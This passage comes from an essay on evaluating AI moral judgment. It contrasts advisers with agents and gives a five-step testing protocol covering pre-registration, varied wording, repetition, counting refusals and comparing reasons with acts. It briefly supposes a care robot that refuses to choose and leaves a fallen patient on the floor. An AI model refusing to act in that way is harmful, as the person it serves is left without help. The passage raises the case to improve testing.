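The difference between advising and acting is clearest when a system refuses to choose. If a user asks whether to move a parent into a care home, a model may reasonably explain what to consider without deciding. But if a care robot finds a patient on the floor who is asking not to be touched, refusing to choose means leaving the patient there. A tester should therefore record what an agent does after refusing and judge that behavior as its choice.

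Advisers and agents also need different tests of how they handle missing information. An adviser can ask the user a question, so testers can leave out an important fact and see whether it asks. An agent may have to look for the fact itself and decide whether it has time to do so. Only three of the 69 studies that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed tested anything like this.

### A short protocol

Himmelreich recommends that researchers register their methods before they start, because anyone who tries enough prompts can find one that gives the result they want. He hadn't done this for his own study. His advice and the problems in the other studies suggest a short procedure:

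1. **Write down the standard first.** For each case, state which answers are acceptable and whether they come from a rule, a survey or a panel of experts. If no answer is clearly unacceptable, use the case to describe the system and don't score its verdict.
2. **Vary the wording.** Use at least four versions, including one that reverses the order of the options and one that swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no". For an agent, also bury the case in the kind of material it will handle at work.
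3. **Repeat the test over time.** Ask the identical question many times to measure the noise, then again on later dates. Save the model version and the system fingerprint. With 100 replies, a percentage is accurate to within about 10 points, so four wordings on two dates take 800 replies per case.
4. **Count refusals separately.** Report how many replies said yes, said no, were unclear or refused, and don't leave any of them out of the total.
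5. **Compare reasons with acts.** Change the fact that the system's reason depends on and see whether its choice changes. If the system will act for itself, put it in a simulator and record what it does.
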